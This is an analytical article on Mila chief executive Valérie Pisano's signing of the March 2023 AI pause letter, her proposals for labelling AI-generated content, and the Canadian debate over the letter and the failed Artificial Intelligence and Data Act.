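# Valérie Pisano and the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training

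## Pisano's reasons in her own words

In March 2023 Valérie Pisano, who runs the Montreal AI research institute Mila, signed the open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. She set out her views on AI twice in the following months, in an interview for The New York Times' *Canada Needs to Hurry on A.I. Oversight, Experts Warn* (27 May 2023) and in an essay for the July issue of the Canadian magazine Maclean's. Neither text mentions her signature. Connecting the reasons she gave there to her decision to sign is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, since both texts concern the gap between AI and the law that the letter's signatories also wanted to close.

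Her other remarks from that spring reveal less about her reasons. In a French-language release from Mila a few days before the letter appeared, about a book on AI governance by the institute and UNESCO, she said that society's choices over the next few years would greatly affect humanity's future. On 29 March, as several purported signatories denied signing the letter, she confirmed to the press that Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, had knowingly signed it. *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt in AI development* (Patriquin, 2023) reports that confirmation but nothing about her own reasons. She also recorded a podcast episode for the Conference Board of Canada, *Valérie Pisano on the Rise of AI and ChatGPT*. The Board's description lists among its topics why "AI leaders" wanted a temporary pause, but quotes none of her answers.

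Mila's *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2023) summarized the letter and attributed to its signatories the view that AI with intelligence to rival that of humans can pose serious threats to society and humanity. Pisano did not make this claim in the essay or the interview.

### Speed, slow law and self-policing

Pisano's argument begins with how quickly ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached ordinary people. In Maclean's, she wrote that its release in the fall of 2022 had "pushed us past a point of no return", with 100 million users within weeks and competitors such as Google's Bard close behind. Although Mila regularly brings experts together to discuss AI governance, she wrote, "even we didn't expect this innovation to reach our everyday lives this quickly". She told the Times that the technology was arriving "much, much faster than anything we've seen before". The same article cited an estimate by analysts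 at the Swiss bank UBS that ChatGPT had more than 200 million monthly users in April 2023, double the number in January, although growth showed signs of levelling off.

Pisano said the new tools had mastered human language, but she was surprised and worried by how quickly people adopted them. She made no forecast about systems beyond GPT-4.

Meanwhile, the law had hardly changed. She wrote that most countries had no AI-specific rules and no clear penalties for misuse. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy, and China had drafted rules that would require security assessments of tools that generate text, images or code. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) might not be in force until 2025. In the Times interview, she called the resulting gap "a disequilibrium that is really worrisome".

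This premise holds for AI-specific law but is weaker for law in general, because regulators were already applying older privacy statutes. By late May 2023, the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts were investigating whether ChatGPT had collected, used or disclosed Canadians' data without proper consent. But privacy law does little to protect voters from being deceived by a convincing fake of a candidate, which is closer to what Pisano had in mind.

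No such law was in place. "In the absence of any meaningful guardrails", by which she evidently meant legal ones, Canadians had to rely on "the judgment and good faith of regular internet users and businesses" to prevent harm. Pisano considered this inadequate. She argued that Canada could not leave oversight exclusively to the firms building the technology, as governments had essentially done with social media companies like Facebook. That approach, she said, had had "some negative impacts on fair elections".

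Her only evidence on this point is the comparison with Facebook, which is inexact. Social networks mostly circulate what other people have made, whereas a chatbot's developer supplies the system that writes the text. If anything, this difference helps her case, since it gives a legislature a clearer party to regulate. By saying "exclusively", Pisano left companies a share of the work and objected to company policy as the only check.

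Pisano concluded that governments, nationally and internationally, would at some point have to declare it "legal or illegal" to present a machine's work as a person's. Taken literally, that leaves the choice open, but her discussion of penalties makes sense only if the practice is made illegal.

### Labels and penalties

Pisano's main proposal was that AI-generated content be labelled, an idea she took from the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft. Developers and companies would have to disclose when they use or promote such content. She wrote that Canada should consider adopting the measure as soon as possible, and she told the Times that the government could immediately require labels on AI-generated text, images and voices. The labels could take different forms, such as watermarks on pictures from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, or disclaimers on audio files, as long as anyone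 who encountered the content knew at once that it was made with the help of AI.

Pisano argued for labels on the grounds that people place too much trust in generative AI. She wrote that ChatGPT delivers errors with authority and in a human-like cadence, and that it was not designed to find correct answers, whereas a search engine's algorithms give priority to more credible websites. She gave two examples. When James Manyika, a senior Google executive, asked Bard for books about inflation on the television programme 60 Minutes, none of the titles it suggested existed. When a user entered Pisano's name with "AI" and "Montreal", ChatGPT invented a biography. She also wrote that generative AI had made it possible to "counterfeit people", as criminals counterfeit money.

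As an example of disclosure in practice, Pisano described a professor who works with Mila. He lets students use ChatGPT to compile the literature reviews at the start of their papers, provided they note which parts the chatbot wrote. They must also check its facts and make sure the sources it cites exist.

She wanted disclosure of sources too. She said the EU draft would require any company deploying a generative tool to publish a summary of the copyrighted data used to train it. She imagined a bank's financial planning bot that would name the specific sources it had looked at before suggesting three courses of action. She also thought labelling would make it easier to check what had "inspired" an AI-generated picture. Artists had already sued over the use of their images.

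But the bank and the artists need different things. An artist might find her own work in a summary of a model's training data. A bank customer could not learn from that summary which documents lay behind one piece of advice, because a language model does not ordinarily record which training texts shaped a given answer. To give customers that information, the bank would have to build a service that retrieves and cites documents. The training-data summary is the one part of Pisano's proposal that applies before a product's release, since a developer has to keep records during training to publish it. Luke Stark, who studies the history and ethics of AI at Western University in Ontario, told the Times that the origin of training material was "clearly a big issue" and had been somewhat lost in the hype.

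Pisano believed penalties should depend on the level of risk. A picture of Pope Francis in a puffy winter coat, made with the image generator Midjourney, poses no threat, and Instagram could handle it with an ordinary "report" button. Using AI to mislead in journalism or politics "could be disastrous". She proposed no penalty amounts or regulator, and she did not address how anyone would sort harmless fakes from dangerous ones before they spread. That is difficult because the same generator can produce both, and the difference lies mostly in how people use the picture, which a court can judge only afterwards.

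### What labels could do about disinformation

In the week that the Times article appeared, fake AI-generated pictures that seemed to show a building on fire near the Pentagon circulated online, and stock prices plunged. A label could have prevented the fall only if the image generator had marked the pictures, the mark had survived copying and reposting, and platforms had displayed it before traders reacted. A law can require a cooperative developer to add the mark, but whoever spreads the fake has every reason to remove it or to choose a tool that never adds one. Canadian law also has limited reach over an anonymous developer abroad. Once most AI pictures carry labels, an unlabelled forgery may look more trustworthy.

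Text is harder still to label, because a notice above a chatbot's answer is lost when someone copies the answer into a post. Pisano's warning that generative tools would supply "infinite amounts of disinformation" was at least partly about text.

A label also doesn't settle whether something is true. The invented biography of Pisano would be just as false with a notice attached. Knowing that a chatbot wrote it gives a reader a useful reason to check it, but somebody still has to do the checking. In the classroom example, the students do it and answer to a professor for the result. Most internet users have no such duty or supervisor. Pisano had complained about relying on the judgment of ordinary users, and labels alone would give those users better information but still leave much to their judgment.

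Her wording is also very broad. She was comfortable, for example, with using Compose AI, a writing extension for Google's Chrome browser, to email an airline for a refund, but a duty to label anything made "with an assist from machines" would apply to that email. She expected AI to help workers in almost every sector. If it does, most office documents would carry the label, and readers would learn little from it. A workable rule would need a threshold, which she did not propose.

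The proposal works best with companies that intend to comply, because two of its benefits don't depend on catching anyone who lies. When Pisano wrote, Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, was greeting millions of teenagers with "Hi, what's up?" A government can require a company like Snapchat to disclose that its bot is a bot. One benefit Pisano named is that users can then decide how far to let machine output into their personal lives. She also expected labels to force some AI literacy on people who don't think of themselves as "tech-y".

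The penalty is the main deterrent to people who deceive deliberately, but a labelling rule could still help by simplifying the offence. A prosecutor would have to show that AI made the content and that the defendant passed it off as human work, but not that the content was false. The rule would not make the defendant easier to identify.

The Times, paraphrasing Pisano, listed job market disruptions and election disinformation as dangers that immediate steps such as labels could help with. The article does not explain how labels would help with job disruptions, and the mechanism is not obvious. Some customers may prefer human work and use labels to find it, but an employer could still replace a clerk with a chatbot and label everything it produces.

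### Bengio's account of his signature

Bengio, by contrast, explained his signature directly in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, written soon after he signed. He said he wanted to alert the public to an acceleration "at the expense of the precautionary principle and ethics". Machines could now converse with people and pretend to be human. He feared that someone would misuse that power for political purposes, and that increasingly powerful tools would concentrate power in the hands of a few individuals, companies or countries. He would probably not have signed a year earlier.

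Pisano and Bengio were both surprised by the pace of AI progress, worried about disinformation and machines that pass for people, and wanted governments to move faster. But Bengio also argued that commercial competition since ChatGPT had given the less cautious companies an advantage, and that there was a real risk they would rush to develop giant systems and abandon their habits of transparency and open science. He suspected that many people inside these companies were hoping for regulation that would put competitors on equal terms. A pause in training could, at least in principle, interrupt a race between developers, but Pisano wrote about products and their users and did not discuss such a race in her essay.

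Bengio also said that someone might develop autonomous systems that depart from human goals. He considered that risk harder to predict than misuse, and he distanced himself from much of what "long-termists", who give great weight to the far future, had written about threats to humanity's existence. Pisano did not mention the possibility of such systems in 2023. Bengio noted that other signatories did not necessarily share his answers, so his reasons do not establish hers.

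### A pause in training and harms from deployment

The main difficulty in reading Pisano's published reasons as reasons for signing is that they mostly concern deployment, the release of finished models for people and businesses to use. The letter, reprinted in Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023), calls for a pause in "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". ChatGPT, Bard, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and My AI were already available to the public when she wrote. Even if every lab had followed the letter from the first day, someone could still have made the Pentagon pictures in May, and ChatGPT would still have been inventing biographies. She was also worried by how quickly people were taking up released products, and a pause would not have slowed that either.

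The best reply is that a pause gives lawmakers time to make rules. Bengio made this point when he wrote that laws take time to pass and regulatory frameworks take time to put in place. According to Fortune (2023), the signatories asked governments to use the six months to accelerate AI governance dramatically, with new authorities to track advanced AI and the large data centres that train it, and with rules on liability. They also asked for ways to watermark AI-generated content and establish its provenance. Pisano's own remedy was watermarks, so her essay and the letter share one specific proposal. She could have signed because of the demands on governments and seen the pause as a way to keep the problem from growing while lawmakers caught up, but nothing in the essay or the interview confirms this or rules it out.

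Companies must train a model before they release it, so a pause in training would also delay the release of more fluent models, which make better counterfeits. Bengio drew this connection when he warned of what people could do with "these tools and their descendants". Pisano did not make it, though it would have supported her argument.

The objection about timing is harder to answer. A six-month pause starting at the end of March 2023 would have ended in late September. Pisano did not expect AIDA to be in force before 2025, at least fifteen months later, and the EU had already spent two years drafting its Act. The letter called for "at least" six months, which allowed for an extension, but covering Canada's timetable would have taken a pause of about 21 months. Parliament might have passed a narrow labelling law sooner, but that would not have needed a pause, because a government can require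 watermarks on the output of existing models even while developers train new ones.

The events of those six months complicate the reply further. No lab is known to have paused training in response to the letter. In September, however, the Future of Life Institute (2023) pointed to a strengthened EU draft law, hearings in the US Congress on large-scale risks and emergency meetings at the White House. The institute had published the letter and had an interest in presenting it as a success, and the letter may not have caused these events. Most of them were also meetings and drafts rather than laws in force. But to the extent that the letter did contribute, it worked as an alarm without bringing about a pause.

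Bengio had expected roughly that. He thought tech giants were unlikely to slow down, and he wanted to put the issue "on more radar screens". Someone with Pisano's published reasons could sign for the same purpose, to press governments to act, and the mismatch between training and deployment would then matter much less. It would still be a serious problem for anyone who defended the pause itself as a remedy for the harms she described.

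### Later statements on extinction and superintelligence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio is listed second among the signatories. Pisano is not among the first fifty, and it is unclear whether she signed.

Two years later, her public appearances focused more on the development of the technology itself. In June 2025 she was the guest on Public Policy Forum's *The totally unregulated rise of agentic AI* (2025), a podcast episode about AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the Forum's description, she discusses why people underestimate the technology and whether governments should put the brakes on its unregulated development. The Forum also states, without citing a source, that agentic AI could make 40 percent of today's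 skills irrelevant within five years.

In October 2025, she signed a second text from the Future of Life Institute. The institute used it to call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agreed that developers would keep the work safe and under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* names her among dozens of Canadian signatories.

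Her 2023 proposals on labels and penalties cannot explain this signature, because the prohibition concerns systems that nobody had yet built or released. In the Maclean's essay, she mentioned superintelligence only as a false impression that ChatGPT gave its users. Her view may have changed as the technology advanced, or she may have had wider concerns in 2023 that she left out of the essay. BetaKit quotes the comment Bengio attached to his signature but includes no comment from Pisano.

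## How the letter was received in Canada

In Canada, the Montreal AI research consortium IVADO backed the pause letter almost at once. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a two-sentence notice dated 31 March, it announced that several of its leaders had signed, but did not name them. The closest it came to giving a reason was to call the development of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, "rapid and unchecked". IVADO also made the request sound broader than it was, because the letter expressly exempted AI development below its GPT-4 threshold.

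AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a non-profit that works on AI policy, explained its position more fully. In *AIGS Canada's statement on FLI's Pause Giant AI Experiments Open Letter*, Tessari L'Allié wrote that a pause was "unlikely to be sufficient on its own" but strongly supported the letter as a step in the debate. He said AI capabilities were vastly outpacing governance, and companies were releasing systems without public consultation or proper safety checks. This is close to Pisano's worry that the law moves too slowly, and a pause in training addresses neither concern well. That matters less for AIGS Canada because it did not expect a pause to solve the problem.

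Tessari L'Allié singled out two signatories, Bengio and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics who studies AI regulation, so her signature showed that support extended beyond Montreal and computer science. Her signature does not show how much of the letter she agreed with. Another signatory, Emad Mostaque of the British company Stability AI, tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea, according to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

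### Doubts that anyone would stop

Patriquin, the Quebec correspondent of the business news site The Logic, called the letter "little more than a bump in the news cycle" less than three weeks after it appeared (*A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry*, 2023). He thought people had noticed it mostly because Elon Musk signed it. Bengio told him that he knew of no company that had stopped training since the letter.

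Patriquin's column is sympathetic to Bengio's fears, but he doubted that market competition would allow restraint. His main example was Google. In 2018, after employees complained, the company declined to renew a contract to supply the Pentagon with AI for drones. Around 2021, it declined to release a chatbot that two of its researchers had built, because the chatbot did not meet its safety and fairness standards. Then Microsoft added ChatGPT's technology to its Bing search engine, Google lost about $100 billion in market value, and its chief executive announced AI features for Google's own search engine. Patriquin concluded that competition had ended Google's caution. He recalled that Facebook had outpaced legislation in its early years, and he expected AI to outpace attempts to restrain it too.

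The Google episode supports the case for a collective pause. If one careful company cannot hold back while its rivals advance, that is a reason to ask all of them to stop together. But the same pressure makes a voluntary pause unlikely, because any lab that complied would fall behind those that did not. The letter therefore called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly, and Patriquin's history of failed legislation is more relevant to that proposal. The parallel with social media is imperfect, since Ottawa had tabled AIDA five months before ChatGPT's release, whereas Facebook had grown for years before most legislatures took an interest. Pisano also compared AI to Facebook, but as a reason to legislate.

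### The charge of distraction

Other critics thought the letter was about the wrong problems. *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future*, an essay published in The Conversation soon after Italy banned ChatGPT, makes this case with Canada in mind. Its author objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because it presents language models as a step toward superintelligence. The author noted that many researchers regard them as "stochastic parrots", systems that repeat what they have learned online and only appear intelligent.

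The essay lists harms that needed immediate attention. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on huge amounts of online text for commercial ends, which raised copyright questions. The company's use of personal information looked much like that of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had also collected its data from the open internet. Two other open letters, from Canadian artists and civil liberties organizations, had called for stronger AI governance and received less attention. The author also feared that alarm about the distant future would rush AIDA through before the government had consulted the people AI affects, benefiting the few firms that already dominated research.

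The criticism is partly right, since the letter does not mention copyright or privacy. But the letter did address some present concerns. It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away jobs, and it called for watermarking and liability for harm. The essay's claim that ChatGPT was "obviously not a path to superintelligence" was a forecast, and the harms the essay lists would need attention whether or not the forecast was right.

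Sasha Luccioni, a Montreal-based researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar objection. She told VICE that the letter was "essentially misdirection" toward hypothetical powers and harms, and that its remedy was "very vague and ineffective". She would have preferred more transparency about training data and capabilities, or laws on where and when language models can be used. Pisano, who signed the letter, also called for disclosure of training data in her Maclean's essay.

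Critics who call the pause letter a distraction assume that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. The two neglected letters are some evidence for this, but they might have attracted little notice anyway. The pause letter may also have made reporters and politicians more willing to listen to complaints about existing products, as Pisano's interviews that spring may suggest.

### Objections to other warnings

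Several Canadian executives criticized AI alarm that spring without addressing the pause. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Toronto AI developer Cohere, worried that real concerns would be "washed out by concerns informed by science fiction". *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Snyder, 2023) reports that he was talking about the fixation on extinction in an April interview. Gomez thought superhuman AI entirely possible, but found it "virtually unthinkable" that people would give it access to nearly all of society's most sensitive systems. Patriquin's column quotes his worry about science fiction directly before a remark by the American computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had dismissed the letter as "fearmongering and AI hype", so a reader could easily take Gomez's remark as a reply to the letter too.

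Sara Hooker, who headed the non-profit research lab Cohere for AI, spoke in Toronto in June about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Brownell (2023) reports in *Cohere for AI head urges 'a more serious discussion' on AI risk* that Hooker had not signed the statement, partly because it was short enough to read aloud in full on a panel. That complaint would not apply to the pause letter, which was several paragraphs long and made specific demands. Shelby Austin of the Toronto company Arteria AI, on the same panel, also thought people were paying too much attention to AI's apocalyptic potential. She added that technological progress had historically created jobs, though that would not comfort someone who lost one.

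Nicole Janssen, co-chief executive of the Edmonton company AltaML, called the extinction statement "outlandish". She wanted policymakers to do more to ensure responsible development, but believed that inciting fear would distract from that work. Critics of the pause letter made a similar argument, although Snyder does not report that Janssen criticized the letter in this way. Janssen also played down the split. After a June meeting between AI leaders and the deputy prime minister, which Bengio attended, she said the participants were "all very closely aligned".

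In public discussion, the debate over a pause soon merged with the debate over existential risk. The University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management used the March letter to introduce *Gillian Hadfield, Pedro Domingos and Jérémie Harris speak to Steve Paikin*, but the question for the speakers was whether AI threatens humanity's existence. In the published conversation, Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Paikin that most AI researchers do not think it does. One can accept that and still want a pause, for instance because of disinformation.

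*Seeking a reality check for AI* (Lougheed, 2023) also presented the letter alongside calmer views that were not responses to it. Jennifer Flanagan, who runs the youth science network Actua, saw "a lot of good" in chatbots and wanted teachers and parents to help manage the risks. Elissa Strome, who directs Canada's national AI strategy at the research organization CIFAR, was more worried about the natural resources that AI consumes, a concern the letter did not raise.

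### Quebec's press and politicians

Quebec's French-language press was reporting calls for AI regulation before the letter appeared. On 20 March, La Presse ran a story about a "cri d'alarme" (cry of alarm) over the need to regulate AI quickly. On 29 March, it reported in a headline that Musk, Bengio and a thousand experts were asking for a six-month pause. A week later, Le Devoir reported in a headline that Pierre Fitzgibbon, the provincial economy and innovation minister, wanted to prevent AI from going off the rails.

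On 12 April, the Quebec government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which it had set up in 2020, to study how to regulate AI responsibly and whether the public would accept the technology. The same day, Frédéric Beauchemin, the Liberal opposition's innovation critic, met researchers at Mila at the minister's invitation. In the Parti libéral du Québec's *Déclaration du porte-parole de l'opposition officielle en matière d'innovation* (2023), he said the conversations confirmed that a national public discussion of AI was imperative. He asked the governing Coalition Avenir Québec to let Quebecers see and understand what the technology involved.

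Beauchemin mentioned neither the letter nor a pause. He also wanted Quebec to "garder le cap" (stay the course) as a leader in AI, which fits awkwardly with a request to stop training the most powerful models. His statement may reflect the attention the letter had brought to Mila two weeks earlier, but it is not an endorsement of the letter.

On 26 April, the National Assembly's library gave legislators a 19-page briefing, *ChatGPT, qu'es-tu?* (Houle, 2023), which included one paragraph on the letter in the part about GPT-4. Houle named Bengio, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and wrote that they were concerned a commercial race could affect society and future generations. She cited no critics of the letter and did not recommend a pause. Much of the briefing is about ChatGPT's errors and its effects on schools, jobs and copyright.

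Houle also pointed out that any federal response would be limited because provinces govern consumer protection and contracts, so AIDA would protect Quebecers only in part. The letter addressed "governments" in general, which in Canada meant both federal and provincial governments.

### What researchers told the INRS team

*Sciences et dissonances*, by Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues, covers a wider group than the people who chose to speak publicly through letters and columns. The team, led from the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS) in Montreal, invited 89 AI specialists at Canadian institutions for interviews and spoke to 19 by video in summer 2023, for one to three hours each. About 63 percent worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the rest mostly in the social sciences. About 47 percent were in Quebec, 21 percent in Ontario and 16 percent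 in Alberta.

The interviewees disagreed about a moratorium, but most were sceptical of talk about existential risk and preferred to discuss specific problems they considered manageable. Several suspected that the warnings were a way to attract funding or concentrate resources. One argued that a moratorium would benefit "early adopters", because companies already ahead would stay ahead and nobody else could join. Others were more sympathetic, including one who thought that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Canadian pioneer of the field, meant well and had been the only researchers to raise concerns.

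The argument about early adopters is weaker against this letter than against a general moratorium. Start-ups could still have trained models up to GPT-4's level, but OpenAI could not have trained a stronger one. If every lab had obeyed the pause, competitors would have had time to catch up, though OpenAI would have kept selling GPT-4.

There is little evidence for the suspicion about funding. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues note that on 13 April, 22 days after Bengio backed the moratorium, Quebec granted Mila $21 million for socially beneficial AI research. They count from the date on the letter, which became public about a week later. Governments rarely arrange a grant that large in a few weeks, and the study offers no evidence that the letter influenced this one.

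A more serious problem is that few members of Mila or of the Vector Institute, its Toronto counterpart, replied, and the team suspected that dissatisfied researchers were more likely to take part. The institutes where support for the letter might have been strongest are therefore probably underrepresented. The interviews also took place after the extinction statement, and the questions covered both the letter and later remarks by well-known researchers and executives. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues wrongly list Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman as signatories of the letter, and in one passage they describe the proposed pause as lasting eighteen months rather than six. The study is good evidence that scepticism about existential risk was common among Canadian researchers outside the main institutes, but it cannot show what share of the field opposed a six-month pause.

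It also found that nearly everyone agreed, at least on the surface, on one subject, disinformation. Many interviewees worried more about ordinary users who accept a chatbot's false answers than about deliberate propagandists. Pisano had raised both problems in Maclean's, so her published reasons were closer to these sceptics' concerns than the letter's language about digital minds was.

### Pisano's place in the coverage

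Hardly anyone in Canada discussed Pisano's signature. The coverage treated the letter as Bengio's, as Mila itself had done. The French-language notice that Mila (2023) sent to the press on 29 March opened with Bengio and listed six other notable signatories, including Musk, Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but not Pisano, the institute's own chief executive. The first sentence of IT World Canada's *Hundreds of AI actors call for a pause* follows Mila's wording closely, and BetaKit ran the headline *Sam Altman isn't worried—but Yoshua Bengio is*. Lougheed and Houle also named Bengio but not Pisano. In The Logic's news brief of 29 March, Patriquin mentioned Pisano only as the person who confirmed Bengio's signature, and his April column didn't mention her.

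Reporters had good reason to concentrate on Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was answering questions about the letter. As a result, Canadian critics responded to his warnings or to the letter's text, and nobody publicly examined whether Pisano's narrower argument about labels and slow legislation was a good reason to sign. The focus on Bengio lasted, and Patriquin (2025) later reported that prominent people in Canadian AI blamed the pessimism of Bengio and Hinton for damaging the sector's reputation abroad.

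## From a pause to a law: the campaign for Canada's AI bill and its outcome

The Canadian government used the pause letter as a new argument for a bill it had already written. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, had tabled AIDA in June 2022 as one of three proposed laws in Bill C-27. In mid-April 2023 the bill was still at second reading, the stage at which the House of Commons approves a bill in principle. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law* that Champagne had tweeted news stories about the letter and about Bengio's concerns, and had urged MPs to move AIDA forward. On 14 April, he held an "emergency meeting" of his AI advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired. Hemmadi's account does not suggest that Champagne wanted a pause.

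Mila then circulated an open letter backing the bill. The letter came out on 18 April, about three weeks after the pause letter. The signatories asked MPs to "strongly and urgently support" AIDA and to adopt it before the summer. They called the bill "directionally sound" and argued that if Canada was among the first countries with an AI law, buyers around the world would turn to Canadian companies.

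### Who backed the bill

The letter supporting AIDA had 78 signatories when The Logic published Hemmadi's report, including Bengio, the heads of several technology companies, professors in Alberta and Montreal, and partners at the law firm BLG. A day later, IVADO, whose leaders had signed the pause letter, also backed the bill in *Support for C-27’s Bill Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023). But people could support AIDA without sharing the pause letter's fears. Nicole Janssen of AltaML signed the AIDA letter, though she later dismissed the statement on extinction.

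The Logic also obtained an email in which an unnamed Mila executive asked people to sign the letter. The executive wrote that the minister was concerned and had "solicited the support" of his council, and that opposition tactics could delay the bill until 2024. So the campaign was at least partly a response to a minister's request, and Mila is one of three institutes in a federal AI program worth nearly $569 million. These facts are a reason to treat the letter as lobbying in which the government was involved. They don't show that the signatories were insincere, and Bengio was still arguing for the bill in Parliament ten months later.

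According to the email, Hinton had signed, along with the chief executives of National Bank, Cirque du Soleil and other large companies. None of them appeared on the published list. A spokesperson for Mila said that Hinton had withdrawn and the organizers had decided to publish a short list of people from the "immediate AI ecosystem". Hemmadi reports no reason for Hinton's withdrawal.

It is unclear whether Pisano signed. Neither Hemmadi nor IT World Canada's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* names her among the signatories, but neither report prints the full list. The best evidence that she supported the bill is a paraphrase in The New York Times in May, which said that she and others in Canadian research and industry were asking the government to increase oversight through Bill C-27 and to move quickly. In Maclean's, Pisano attributed the call to expedite AIDA to "scientists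 and corporate stakeholders", without mentioning that her institute had circulated their letter. Her only complaint about the bill was its timetable.

### What AIDA would have required

Most of AIDA's duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems, a term the bill left for cabinet to define. Under the text Champagne tabled, those responsible for such a system would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that those measures worked, and keep records. They would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister if its use caused or was likely to cause material harm. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then did, a company would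 have faced a fine of up to $25 million or 5 percent of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

Pisano's main proposal, a duty to label AI-generated content, was not in the original bill. In November 2023, Champagne sent the Commons industry committee amendments that came closer to it. They would have required companies offering general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT to make their best efforts to ensure that the public could identify the output as AI-generated.

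### The dispute over an imperfect law

Executives at AI start-ups and at large firms using the technology complained that the bill was vague. They warned that it left crucial details, including the meaning of "high-impact", to future regulations, and that the uncertainty could stifle innovation.

Digital-rights groups thought AIDA was too narrow. On 14 March, two weeks before the pause letter became public, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a Canadian coalition, asked opposition leaders to vote AIDA down and let the rest of C-27 proceed. Seven other organizations and nine individuals, including Luke Stark of Western University, joined the request (ICLMG, *Party leaders urged to vote against the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, 2023). They objected that the bill exempted government institutions, including national security agencies, and cited the federal police's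 unlawful use of Clearview AI's facial recognition software. Like the businesses, they thought the bill left too much to regulations.

Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa law professor who sat on Champagne's advisory council, saw Mila's letter but did not sign it. She agreed that Canada urgently needed to regulate AI. But she said that the government had consulted nobody before tabling the bill, and that the bill would put the minister responsible for "supporting and encouraging AI innovation" in charge of enforcing it. She told IT World Canada that the government was asking Parliament to "sign a blank cheque".

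In *Why the Government Should Hit the Regenerate Button on Its AI Bill*, her colleague Michael Geist (2023) proposed scrapping AIDA, making privacy reform the priority and holding a real public consultation on AI. He counted at most 43 sitting days before the summer and thought Parliament could not properly review and pass the bill in that time.

Geist quoted a milder version of Mila's letter than the one in the news reports. In it, the signatories asked the parties to "move AIDA forward" before the summer, rather than "adopt" it, as in the reported version, and they expected the committee to amend the bill. Geist's point about the calendar is weaker against that request, because the bill could reach a committee by summer, and it did on 24 April, when the House passed it at second reading.

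The backers presented the missing detail as a strength, since cabinet can change regulations more easily than Parliament can amend a law. Scassa replied that making regulations is "not particularly agile" either, and noted that the government expected to need at least two more years to finish them. The critics had the better argument here, because a law that takes effect in 2025 and gets most of its content from cabinet is a poor response to a technology whose pace, according to the backers, "requires timely action". But starting again would have taken even longer, with no guarantee of a better bill.

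### Whether AIDA fits the pause letter

AIDA would not have stopped anyone from training a model more powerful than GPT-4, though a Canadian lab would have had to manage and record the risks. The bill covered development as well as deployment, but it set no limit on a model's capability or the computing power used to train it. The companies closest to training such a model were mostly American, and a Canadian law could apply to them mainly through the products they offered in Canada.

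Still, supporting both the pause and AIDA was consistent. The bill would have provided a rough version of the oversight that the letter's signatories wanted from governments. Anyone who saw the pause as a way to give lawmakers time had good reason to back a law next, especially once it was clear that the labs were not stopping.

The letter had called for a government moratorium if the labs refused to pause, whereas Mila's campaign asked Parliament to pass a bill already before it. This was far more achievable, and it let Champagne agree that AI was moving dangerously fast without asking any company to slow down. The campaign's commercial argument is harder to reconcile with the pause letter, which Bengio had signed partly because he feared commercial competition. Three weeks later he signed a letter promising Canadian firms an advantage from being early. Scassa said of the hurry to be first,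 "There aren't any prizes."

### How the bill died

Bengio kept pressing for the bill, telling the industry committee in February 2024 that Canada "urgently" needed AI legislation and that AIDA was moving in the right direction, according to Tech Newsday's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament* (2024). He wanted some amendments, while other experts had told the committee to withdraw the bill for redrafting or more consultation. In April, nearly 60 organizations, companies and experts repeated that demand in an open letter to Champagne, calling the committee's study "hasty, confusing, and rushed", according to ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024). Bengio himself came to expect the bill to fail, saying in The Logic's *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is ‘unfortunate’* that AIDA "is probably not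 going to go through".

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended the session and killed every bill that had not passed. These included Bill C-27, which had been in committee for more than twenty months.

The backers warned of "significant delays" if the parties did not act before the summer of 2023, and Canada still has no general AI law. That does not prove that passing AIDA in time would have been wise, because its effect would have depended on regulations that nobody had written.

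### What Ottawa has put in its place

The government of Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, chose not to revive AIDA. On 4 June 2026 it released a five-year national strategy, "AI for All", which Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) describes as a targeted policy framework without a new omnibus AI statute. Mach (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, interviewed two technology lawyers who expected Ottawa to add AI safeguards to several other laws. Ariel Laver of Fasken said that industry had feared AIDA might be more restrictive than the EU's AI Act. Max Jarvie of Davies Ward Phillips & Vineberg said the plan dealt mostly with harms such as deepfakes and much less with how companies develop AI. He thought the government had left that gap deliberately, to keep Canada at the forefront of AI development.

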